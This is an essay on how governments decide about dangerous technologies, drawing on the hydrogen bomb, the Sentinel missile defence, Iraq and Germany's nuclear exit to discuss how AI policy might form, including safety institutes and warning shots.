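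Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses people in practically every intellectual task, but the order's term "Super Intelligence" also covers software that recommends films. The order places a binding duty on federal employees concerning the words they use, but it does not require anyone to make a model safer.

The stated reason for Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" is that the old name no longer adequately describes what frontier systems can do. The Hindustan Times gives a more political reason, that the administration wanted to improve the reputation of an unpopular technology, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Trump's own remarks support this to some extent. He told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", according to Business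 Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so he evidently disliked the sound of "artificial". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, groups the order with the renaming of a gulf and a lake, which would make it part of Trump's habit of renaming things rather than a policy on AI.

An opinion article in Talking Points Memo takes the change more seriously. It argues that the name makes a dangerous goal sound normal, so people ask how to win the race to superintelligence instead of whether to enter it. It also argues that the name weakens a warning, because people who fear extinction have used the word for a threshold that nobody should cross without knowing how to control the result, and the president has announced that the country has already crossed it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes a related argument about stories of AI in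 general. It examines one manifesto from each of three camps and concludes that each presents the future of AI as largely settled, which narrows the policies that seem possible. This evidence shows what the manifestos' writers assume, but it can't establish whether the manifestos changed any official's decisions.

The new name could just as well alarm people. To a voter unfamiliar with the subject, "Super Intelligence" may sound more threatening than "AI". A government that claims to have entered the era of superintelligence also makes it harder to argue that regulation is premature. An inexpensive survey could measure the difference in reaction by using one term for half of its respondents and the other for the rest.

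Trump has since made the word a test of loyalty. He wrote that people who refuse to use it would be "THE ENEMY!", according to Talking Points Memo. Elon Musk promised in October to rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Using the word is cheap talk, since it carries no risk for an executive and reveals little about what he believes. An executive who keeps saying "AI" in front of the president probably means it, because he is taking a risk.

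### Whether symbols acquire force

Defenders of summits and declarations reply that they can matter later even if they change nothing at first. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted non-binding promises on human rights to get Western recognition of Europe's borders. The next year, dissidents in Moscow began recording Soviet violations, and Western governments raised them at later conferences. The Act had no penalties, but critics could now judge the Soviet government by a standard it had approved.

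Something similar may have happened with the Seoul promises. In 2024 companies volunteered to publish safety frameworks, and by the end of 2025 California and New York had passed laws requiring it. The voluntary practice gave legislators a tested idea and made it hard for companies to claim that the requirement was impossible to meet. It also meant that the laws required little that the leading companies were not already doing. Other pledges lapse. In 2024 AI companies signed an accord in Munich to limit the technology's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the next Munich conference. People remember the declarations that led to binding rules, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how often this happens.

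The AI safety institutes are the best test in this field because they are the most concrete result of the first summits. The British institute is weaker evidence than it looks, because in early 2023, months before the Bletchley summit, the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced their plans after the summit, and in 2024 several governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. The summits are a more plausible cause in these cases, although the release of ChatGPT had by then given every government a reason to want its own experts.

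The institutes have gained staff and knowledge. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that it had tested more than 30 leading models. The institutes have also outlasted the enthusiasm that led to their creation, with some changes. The British one dropped its work on bias when it became the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The new names may have signalled a retreat, but they may also have protected the testing work, since the Trump administration had mocked the word "safety" and an agency with that word in its name would have been an easy target.

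By the four tests, the institutes have money and some ability to monitor, but neither Britain nor the United States has given them binding requirements to enforce or penalties to impose. Developers let them test models by agreement and can withdraw that access. The EU's AI Office is the only regulator that can demand access to the most capable models, and its powers come from a law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit.

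## Bargaining and routine inside government

Ministers, officials and military officers usually argue among themselves before their government signs a declaration or orders a weapon. Allison's bureaucratic politics model describes this kind of bargaining, in which people's positions often follow from their jobs. Sometimes the bargaining produces a policy that none of the participants would have chosen.

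### How a policy nobody wanted comes about

Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion network of sensors to detect engineered viruses. The network has a 50% chance of working, in which case it would save $12 billion. The expected saving is $6 billion, so a policy analyst would reject it. The health minister, who would run the network, wants to build all of it. The finance minister opposes it because he has to balance the budget. The science minister wants to spend the money on vaccines. The prime minister can't risk a public quarrel with any of them. She therefore approves a $5 billion first phase, which they all agree to call a study, before anyone has decided whether the country needs the network.

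Two years later, contractors have built half of the network and still can't say whether it will work. Finishing it will cost another $5 billion, and the expected saving is still $6 billion, so a careful analyst now recommends going ahead. The analyst's arithmetic was correct both times, but the public will have paid $10 billion for something worth $6 billion. The network also now has staff and a timetable, which make it harder to stop.

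A small first step can also be good policy. If a $1 billion trial could show for certain whether the network would work, the government would spend the other $9 billion only after a success, and the plan would have an expected net gain of $500 million. The $5 billion phase was a mistake because it committed half the money without showing whether the network would work.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

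The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. American physicists had been thinking since 1942 about a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite heavy forms of hydrogen. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, few people pressed for it after the war until the Soviet test. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces the first recorded recommendation to pursue it to Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons.

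The same event pushed some scientists in the opposite direction. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that Robert Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had supported, with some doubts, the commission's work on the Super since 1947. They turned against it that autumn, when others wanted a crash programme.

In their report of 30 October, the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed making the weapon, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an existing atomic bomb and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. The advisers thought that anyone who used it would be choosing to kill civilians on a vast scale. The majority argued that if the Soviet Union built one, America's stock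 of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

The committee also proposed alternatives to the Super: more uranium and plutonium, battlefield atomic bombs, and "boosted" atomic bombs that contained a little fusion fuel. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive debris. The main report explained that nobody could be sure of a design without testing it. A country that cheated would therefore either risk detection or have a weapon it couldn't rely on.

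The Atomic Energy Commission normally settled questions about new weapons with the Defense Department, but it told Truman that the hydrogen bomb was too far-reaching for that, in a memo printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Its five members disagreed, and accounts of the split differ. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports two in favour, two against and one undecided, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports three opposed. Truman passed the question to a committee of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and Louis Johnson, the defense secretary. Meanwhile Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, kept urging Truman to build the bomb. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a "military-Congressional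 alliance" behind the bomb.

When the three men met on 31 January 1950, Lilienthal argued that the government should first review how far it wanted to rely on nuclear weapons. Acheson agreed that the government needed a review but thought Congress and the press would not wait. The committee recommended finding out whether the bomb would work while the review went ahead. Truman then saw them for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

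In his letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman told the commission to assess whether the weapon was feasible. He left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department, according to the archive's summary in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In public, he said only that he had told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

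The political scientist Warner Schilling made Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb the standard example of a decision that avoids a choice. In *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, Schilling (1961) argued that Truman took the step that seemed to close off the fewest options. Truman did not decide whether to produce the bomb, how much to spend on it or what it was for. Johnson got a start on the weapon, and Acheson got a review of strategy. Lilienthal lost, but at least Truman had not ordered production.

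Truman's step in effect ruled out the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, though no one in the government had studied it seriously. By the advisers' own reasoning, a government could establish that the bomb was feasible only by building and exploding one, which Fermi and Rabi wanted countries to promise not to do. In March, less than six weeks later, Truman secretly approved an all-out programme, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

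The claim that nobody wanted this result is less certain. In mid-January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked for a top-priority effort to find out whether the bomb would work. Truman had told an aide that their memo made a lot of sense, and he gave them roughly what they had asked for. Schilling's account better explains why the decision looked so modest than why it favoured the military. According to Columbia News, *Super Bomb*, a later book by Schilling and Ken Young that uses interviews with more than sixty participants, also traces the conflict to the separate interests of the commission, the weapons laboratory, the Pentagon and others.

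A full analysis might have reached the same answer. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. But Herbert York, who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up soon afterwards without much danger. Proposing the pledge would therefore have carried little risk, even if Stalin had refused it.

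### The Sentinel anti-missile system

Truman's compromise put off a decision about the hydrogen bomb's purpose. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson approved a weapon, and his officials gave contradictory accounts of its purpose.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires missiles at incoming warheads. According to Time's *The ABM*, the White House and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had for years resisted pressure from the armed forces and Congress to build one. Resisting had become harder by the winter of 1966–67, for reasons McNamara listed in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*: the Soviet Union was putting a system around Moscow, China had tested a nuclear-armed missile, and the American design, Nike-X, was nearly ready for production. The Joint Chiefs wanted to use Nike-X to defend 25 cities.

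Johnson met the chiefs and a group of science advisers in January 1967. In *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, a record of the meeting, the adviser James Killian says he sees no need for even a limited system and that going beyond a first step would be "extremely dangerous". He also considers what to build "if politics required the first step". Later that month, Johnson asked Congress for money to deploy a system but said he would delay construction while he sought arms talks with Moscow. The Soviet government did not agree to talks, and by September Johnson had no reason left to wait.

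In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September, McNamara argued that a large missile defense system against the Soviet Union would be futile, because the Soviets could defeat it by adding warheads or decoys, and that both countries could spend $400 billion and end up no safer. He then announced a smaller system against China, later named Sentinel. Near the end he warned that a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons would create pressure to expand the system. Morton Halperin, who had worked for McNamara at the Pentagon, recounts the speech in Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of his book on bureaucratic politics.

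Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, explained the contradiction as a bargain in which each participant got something.

| Participant | What they wanted | What Sentinel gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Defence of 25 cities against Soviet missiles | Production of equipment that they could later expand |
| Senator Richard Russell and other senior senators | A large system against the Soviet Union | Something they could call its first stage |
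| McNamara | No system | A small system, and a public argument against a large one |
| President Johnson | No break with McNamara, the chiefs or Congress before the 1968 election | An answer to the charge that he had left the country undefended |

The Joint Chiefs and leading senators continued to describe Sentinel as the start of a defence against the Soviet Union, McNamara kept saying it was meant for China, and Johnson said nothing. According to Brookings, the first construction looked no different from the start of a large anti-Soviet system. Hardly anybody had asked for a defence against China alone, so Sentinel is a better example of a decision nobody wanted than the hydrogen bomb is.

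McNamara's argument for Sentinel had some basis. China had exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and a few interceptors might stop a few missiles, though not a thousand. But China did not deploy a missile that could reach the whole United States until about 1981, so there was time to wait. According to Time's *The Missing Card*, critics at the time called the Chinese threat "just an excuse" and thought the system was really aimed at the Russians and at Johnson's domestic opponents.

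The importance of bargaining inside the government is harder to judge. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*, a Stanford thesis, tested four explanations, including bureaucratic politics and the national interest, and concluded that each president's domestic political needs best explained the system's official purpose. Halperin also gave domestic politics a large role. Internal bargaining and domestic politics are difficult to separate because the chiefs influenced Johnson largely through their allies in Congress.

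McNamara was wrong about the momentum, however. People who lived near the proposed sites objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the system away from the cities to protect missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union then limited such defences. The only American site completed, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to close it almost at once.

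### Momentum in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, is the usual example of a programme that outlived its purpose. In late 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project continued and carried out its first test in July. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left at the end of 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb, but hardly anyone else left.

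Galison and Bernstein found that virtually no scientist challenged the atomic bomb's development before Germany's defeat, and that the project had taken on "a larger momentum" and purposes beyond its original one. In the autumn of 1944, Oppenheimer and Fermi were already recommending postwar work on the hydrogen bomb, and others hoped that more powerful weapons would keep the peace.

Two facts count against momentum as the main explanation. The country was still fighting Japan, and the project's military supervisors had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. The government had also already built the huge plants that made uranium and plutonium. As with the half-built sensor network, finishing cost much less than starting had, so an analyst who ignored past spending might still have advised continuing. Momentum better explains why so few people asked whether to continue.

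Routine had a clearer effect in August 1945. The army's order of 25 July named the targets and allowed commanders to drop further bombs as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision from Truman. He could still halt this routine within hours. The day after the attack, General Leslie Groves, the project's head, reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, published by The President and the Bomb, reports that Truman told his cabinet he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop.

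### How dangerous technologies become locked in

A president can stop a bombing schedule more easily than he can give up a technology that a country has organised itself around. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this difficulty in 1980. Early on, a government can still change course easily but doesn't know how harmful the technology will be. By the time it finds out, industries, armed forces and alliances depend on the technology. When governments debated the Baruch Plan in 1946, leaders disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity as a whole. Wider agreement came only after the United States and the Soviet Union had built their defences around the bomb.

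Lock-in can also occur when a technology makes disasters rarer but worse. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there is a 2% chance each year of a major war that kills 50 million people, and with them a 0.5% chance of one that kills a billion. Nuclear weapons then raise expected deaths from 1 million to 5 million a year, but over a four-year term they cut the chance of war from nearly 8% to 2%. A leader who mainly hopes to avoid a war while in office will keep them, and so will each successor. These probabilities are invented, and if the yearly chance of war with nuclear weapons were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the weapons would save lives, but leaders would have the same reason to keep them in either case.

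Advanced AI may still be at Collingridge's early stage, since governments disagree about how dangerous it is and few essential services would fail without it. Its risks could also recur for as long as companies keep training stronger systems. If each new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company might accept the risk every time, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe across twenty models would be about 18%.

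### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Closed governments also bargain internally. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership to use new genetic engineering methods to make biological weapons. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and military funding offered a way to rebuild it. Within two years of signing the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed them in secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives the fullest account.

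The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The defence, health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences all took part, which gave them a reason to keep it going. In his memoir *Biowarrior* (2003), Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's senior scientists, described constant rivalry among its managers and thought the results had not justified the money.

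Soviet officials also had a security motive, since many of them believed that the United States had only pretended to give up its own biological weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote that he believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no programme. Secrecy made the belief hard to correct. Most of the diplomats who defended the treaty knew little about the laboratories, and most people who knew about them worked for the programme. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) uses a Kremlin official's papers to show that when a defector revealed the programme in 1989, officials prepared cover stories instead of closing it. By contrast, Truman's advisers lost in 1950 but had been able to put their objections in writing to someone outside the weapons programme.

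### Can't the president just overrule them?

Soon after Allison's book appeared, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner attacked this whole way of explaining policy in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). He pointed out that a president appoints the heads of departments, decides whom to listen to and can dismiss anyone who resists, so their views are not independent of his. Officials also often take positions that one would not expect from their jobs. In 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defense favoured diplomacy in Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military's position. Krasner thought the theory dangerous as well as wrong, because it lets leaders blame the bureaucracy for policy and leaves voters with nobody to punish.

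Bendor and Hammond objected that Allison's bargaining model contains so many assumptions and influences that one can hardly tell what any of them contributes, and that nearly any outcome will fit it. They also objected that the model treats disagreement as a sign of conflicting goals, when people with the same goal may disagree about what will work. Kennedy's advisers argued fiercely during the Cuban missile crisis, but Bendor and Hammond found no evidence that the blockade was a compromise Kennedy didn't want.

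Both objections apply to the hydrogen bomb decision. Lilienthal and Strauss both sat on the Atomic Energy Commission but reached opposite conclusions, and the scientists changed their minds while holding the same jobs. Truman seems to have chosen the option he preferred.

Sentinel is stronger evidence for the theory of bureaucratic politics. Johnson had the authority to overrule the Joint Chiefs, but they could testify to Congress, where powerful senators agreed with them. Bendor and Hammond accept that a president may have to bargain with subordinates who have allies outside the executive branch, or who know much more than he does. They also cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. This finding makes the theory more testable, because it implies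 more bargaining over obscure dangers than over famous ones. Preventing a catastrophe that has never happened is usually an obscure matter, so the theory would predict more bargaining over it.

Leaders also find routine harder to overrule than advice. Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them. Although Kennedy supervised the blockade of Cuba closely, the navy forced Soviet submarines to the surface without his knowledge. Americans learned decades later that those submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Krasner took the navy's actions as a reason for leaders to stay further from the brink of war, which is good advice whichever theory is right.

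### Who tests and controls American AI models

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing of frontier AI among several agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the developers' main point of contact and gave it voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but reserved nuclear risks for the Energy Department. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, got classified testing of cyber threats. There are practical reasons for this division, since the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and the law restricts who may see their secrets. But it also let each agency keep the subject it already controlled, and left none with the power to stop a model's release.

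The Trump administration kept the institute in Commerce under its new name and, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to work with agencies that have the relevant expertise. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would instead make Energy responsible for a compulsory programme. The choice of department could affect the results, because Commerce exists to promote American business, while Energy's laboratories have spent eighty years guarding dangerous knowledge. An official in either department could sincerely believe that the job belongs there.

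Control over AI is even more scattered. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws assigned work to the Justice and Commerce Departments and two other agencies. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain how its rules on deception apply to AI. None of the four was assigned to define what makes a model dangerous.

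The sharpest public dispute has been over the military's use of models. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models for dangers. The two departments' positions fit the theory, since an agency that uses a model has reason to see the developer's restrictions as an obstacle, while one that tests models needs the developer's cooperation. But the president sided with the Pentagon, which fits Krasner's view that presidents decide when they care to. In the dispute over chip exports to China, however, Commerce reportedly delayed measures that Trump had approved.

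### How China drafts its AI rules

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and later work, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traces how China makes its AI rules. Party leaders set broad aims, but scholars, companies and ministries influence the details. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, has been the most active regulator. The science and industry ministries are more concerned with technical progress.

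Bargaining seems to have softened China's rules on generative AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which is nearly impossible. Companies and legal scholars objected. Seven bodies, including the science ministry and the main economic planning agency, issued the final version in July. It required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. The leadership also had its own reasons to relax the rules, because the economy was weak and ChatGPT had just shown that China was behind.

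Scott Singer and Sheehan give more weight to the leadership in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). They found that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident about its technology and economy, and loosens it when it fears falling behind. In their account, the top leaders set the direction and the agencies bargain over the details, much as Krasner would expect. Researchers can compare published drafts and interview advisers, but they can't read the minutes of senior officials' meetings, so they could easily underestimate conflict among those officials.

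The choice of regulator has also influenced which dangers China regulates. The Cyberspace Administration's binding rules deal mainly with what people see online, and since September 2025 they have required companies to label AI-generated content. A technical standards committee has written about the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI for biological weapons, but in a voluntary safety framework.

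## Shocks and the factions that are ready for them

Ministries and agencies usually change policy slowly, because each has routines and allies to protect. But after a terrorist attack or a reactor accident, a government can drop a long-held position within a week. Its new policy depends partly on who had a proposal ready.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained such changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm such as a plane crash. Specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work out proposals, whether or not anyone in power wants them. Elections and shifts in public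 mood change what politicians are willing to do. When a recognised problem, a finished proposal and willing politicians coincide, a policy window opens. It soon closes because attention moves on or people feel they have dealt with the matter.

Suppose a danger is on the agenda in one year out of five, a workable proposal exists in half of all years, and sympathetic leaders hold office in two years out of five. If these are independent, all three coincide in 4% of years. A group that always keeps a workable proposal ready doubles that to 8%.

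People with a favourite proposal look for problems to attach it to. In Kingdon's account, supporters of urban mass transit first offered it as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and later to energy shortages. It may well help with all three, but nobody designed it to address energy shortages.

Organised specialists also affect what a disaster leads to. Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that earthquakes prompted Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did, and he linked this to the scientists and engineers who had long campaigned for earthquake safety. But Kingdon's theory is hard to test because observers can seldom tell that a window was open until a policy has passed.

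### Availability cascades

A shock can also frighten people far more than the evidence justifies. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this happens in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People who know little about a risk treat other people's concern as evidence, and when they repeat that concern, the next person takes it as further evidence. Others join in because expressing doubt would make them look callous. As people talk more about a danger, it becomes easier to imagine and so seems more likely.

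A safe chemical can cause a panic in this way even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose each person who looks into it has a one-in-three chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous, and people announce their views in turn. One time in nine, the first two are both wrong. Even if the third finds the chemical safe, she can reasonably think that two opinions outweigh her own and call it dangerous too. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so a thousand people may end up calling the chemical dangerous because the first two were wrong.

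Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. After an alarm in 1978 the government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed a national law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argued that fear had far outgrown any evidence of harm, but former residents dispute this. The spread of the fear can't settle the dispute, because people repeat true warnings too. Judging whether a fear is exaggerated also requires independent evidence about the risk.

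### The Iraq war as a lesson for AI

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, has suggested that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how governments might react to an AI disaster. He says he is no expert on the war, but his argument is specific enough to check.

When George W. Bush became president in 2001, his advisers disagreed about foreign policy. Vice President Dick Cheney, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and their allies wanted to use American power against hostile regimes. Some of them had called for removing Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, since the late 1990s. Secretary of State Colin Powell was cautious, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, was more interested in Russia and China. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy. In Shlegeris's view, no faction was dominant, and as things stood the country would not have invaded Iraq.

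Then al-Qaeda attacked on 11 September. The attack seemed to confirm the hawks' general view that the United States should deal with its enemies before they struck, even though Iraq had no part in it. American troops invaded Iraq eighteen months later.

Shlegeris concludes from this that a disaster humanity survives could make extreme policies possible, including some only loosely related to what happened. If criminals used AI to kill thousands of people, for instance, people who mainly fear that AI will escape human control might gain influence. He also concludes that officials, rather than the public, would choose the response. They might think seriously about worse disasters to come, as Cheney did about smallpox, and still carry out their plan terribly, as the Bush administration did.

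### What inquiries and historians found

The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that Iraq cooperated in the attacks. It also described Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, arguing for an attack on Iraq at a meeting four days after them. Bush chose to deal with Afghanistan first. Michael Mazarr's *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting* (2007) applies Kingdon's model to these events and treats the attacks as the opening that advocates of regime change had lacked. The evidence so far supports Shlegeris's view.

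But support for removing Saddam extended beyond one faction. In 1998 the House voted 360–38, and the Senate unanimously, for a law that made his removal American policy, and President Clinton signed it. Melvyn Leffler, a historian who interviewed many of the officials involved, concluded in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) that Bush was in charge of the decision, and that fear of another attack and confidence in American power moved him more than hawkish advisers did. Frank Harvey went further in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011), arguing that Al Gore would probably have ended up at war too if he had won the 2000 election. If Harvey is right, the shock mattered mainly because it made any president less willing to tolerate a possible threat.

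The public was also more willing to go to war than Shlegeris suggests. Gallup found that 52% of Americans favoured sending troops to remove Saddam in February 2001, and 74% that November, well before the administration's main campaign for an invasion. But people can support an invasion when polled without demanding one.

Inquiries into the mistaken claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction blame both intelligence agencies and politicians. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had overstated most of their main judgments or lacked evidence for them. A presidential commission reported the next year that no analyst had changed a judgment under political pressure, but that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry (2016) criticised the government for presenting the intelligence with unjustified certainty.

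The hawks' plan also consisted mostly of a goal. They had a military plan for reaching Baghdad, but the Pentagon mostly ignored the State Department's long study of how to govern Iraq afterwards. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of armed men without pay. A clear goal was evidently enough to win the argument in Washington. This is also only one case, and people remember it because the change was so dramatic.

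### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany reversed its nuclear policy much faster. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law gave each reactor an allowance equal to about 32 years of operation, so the last would close around 2022. In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

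On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension, and the day after that she announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. They never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already out of service.

The state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed since 1953, was due to vote on 27 March. Shortly before the election, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published minutes of a meeting with industry. According to the minutes, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, said that politicians were under pressure from the coming state elections, so their decisions were not always rational. Brüderle denied this, and the industry federation disowned its minutes. The Christian Democrats lost power, and the Greens, who won 24% of the vote, provided a state premier for the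 first time. On 30 June the federal parliament voted 513–79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

The June vote came three months after the state election, so the election cannot be the whole explanation. Merkel, a trained physicist, said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the remaining risk. This is a reasonable kind of inference, since the accident was evidence that skilled engineers can misjudge rare events. But Germany doesn't have tsunamis like Japan's, and the government's own reactor safety commission reported in May that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade.

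The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), using hourly power plant data to work out how the system would have run with the reactors open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. Their 2022 version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

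If the figure of 1,100 deaths a year is right, and a severe reactor accident would kill 10,000 people, closing the reactors saved lives only if the yearly chance of such an accident was above 11%. No serious assessment put the chance anywhere near that high. An accident would also force people from their homes and ruin land, but those losses would have to be enormous for the closures to have done more good than harm. The public had watched the explosions at Fukushima on television, but nobody can identify the people whom the extra coal smoke killed.

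Defenders of the exit reply that it mostly restored a policy settled a decade earlier. Merkel's extension had been law for only about three months, and the final date of 2022 was close to the original one. Several of the oldest reactors had also nearly used up their allowances under the 2002 law and would soon have closed. On this view, much of the cost that Jarvis and his co-authors measured came from the decision of 2000 rather than the panic of 2011. This is a good objection to calling the exit an improvised response to Fukushima, but it doesn't make the exit a better policy, because coal pollution is just as deadly when the exit is planned in advance.

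The reply also shows why Germany could act so quickly. The Greens and their allies had spent decades opposing nuclear power, and officials already had a timetable that had once been law. Countries without one, such as France, kept their reactors after the same accident.

### Would a warning shot change anything?

In writing on AI, a warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that might prompt governments to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, argued in 2022 that such incidents probably wouldn't change much. He cited as evidence gain-of-function research, which in the disputed sense means altering a virus to make it spread more easily or cause worse disease.

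Soares thought this research should be far easier to stop than AI development. Governments pay for much of it, so they could stop paying. Few people profit from it, and the danger is easy to explain. Yet after COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, the American government was still funding risky experiments, and campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI companies are rich, their products are useful, and the argument that those products might cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that anyone counting on a sensible government response to an AI incident needed to explain why governments would do better in that case.

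Critics replied that COVID-19 is only one case, and that governments that fail at one problem may handle a harder one well. They also argued that a warning shot might work by persuading AI companies and researchers, even if governments did nothing. Others pointed out that campaigners for major American laws often expect to wait six to ten years, and Soares was writing less than three years after the pandemic began. One participant was less optimistic, recalling a finding that governments can easily ban things as long as nobody really wants them, whereas people do want AI.

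COVID-19 also differs from the warning shots people imagine for AI because nobody has established that research caused the pandemic. This weakens Soares's comparison, since an official who thought the virus had spread naturally from animals could see COVID-19 as a reason to do more virus research.

### Virus research before and after COVID-19

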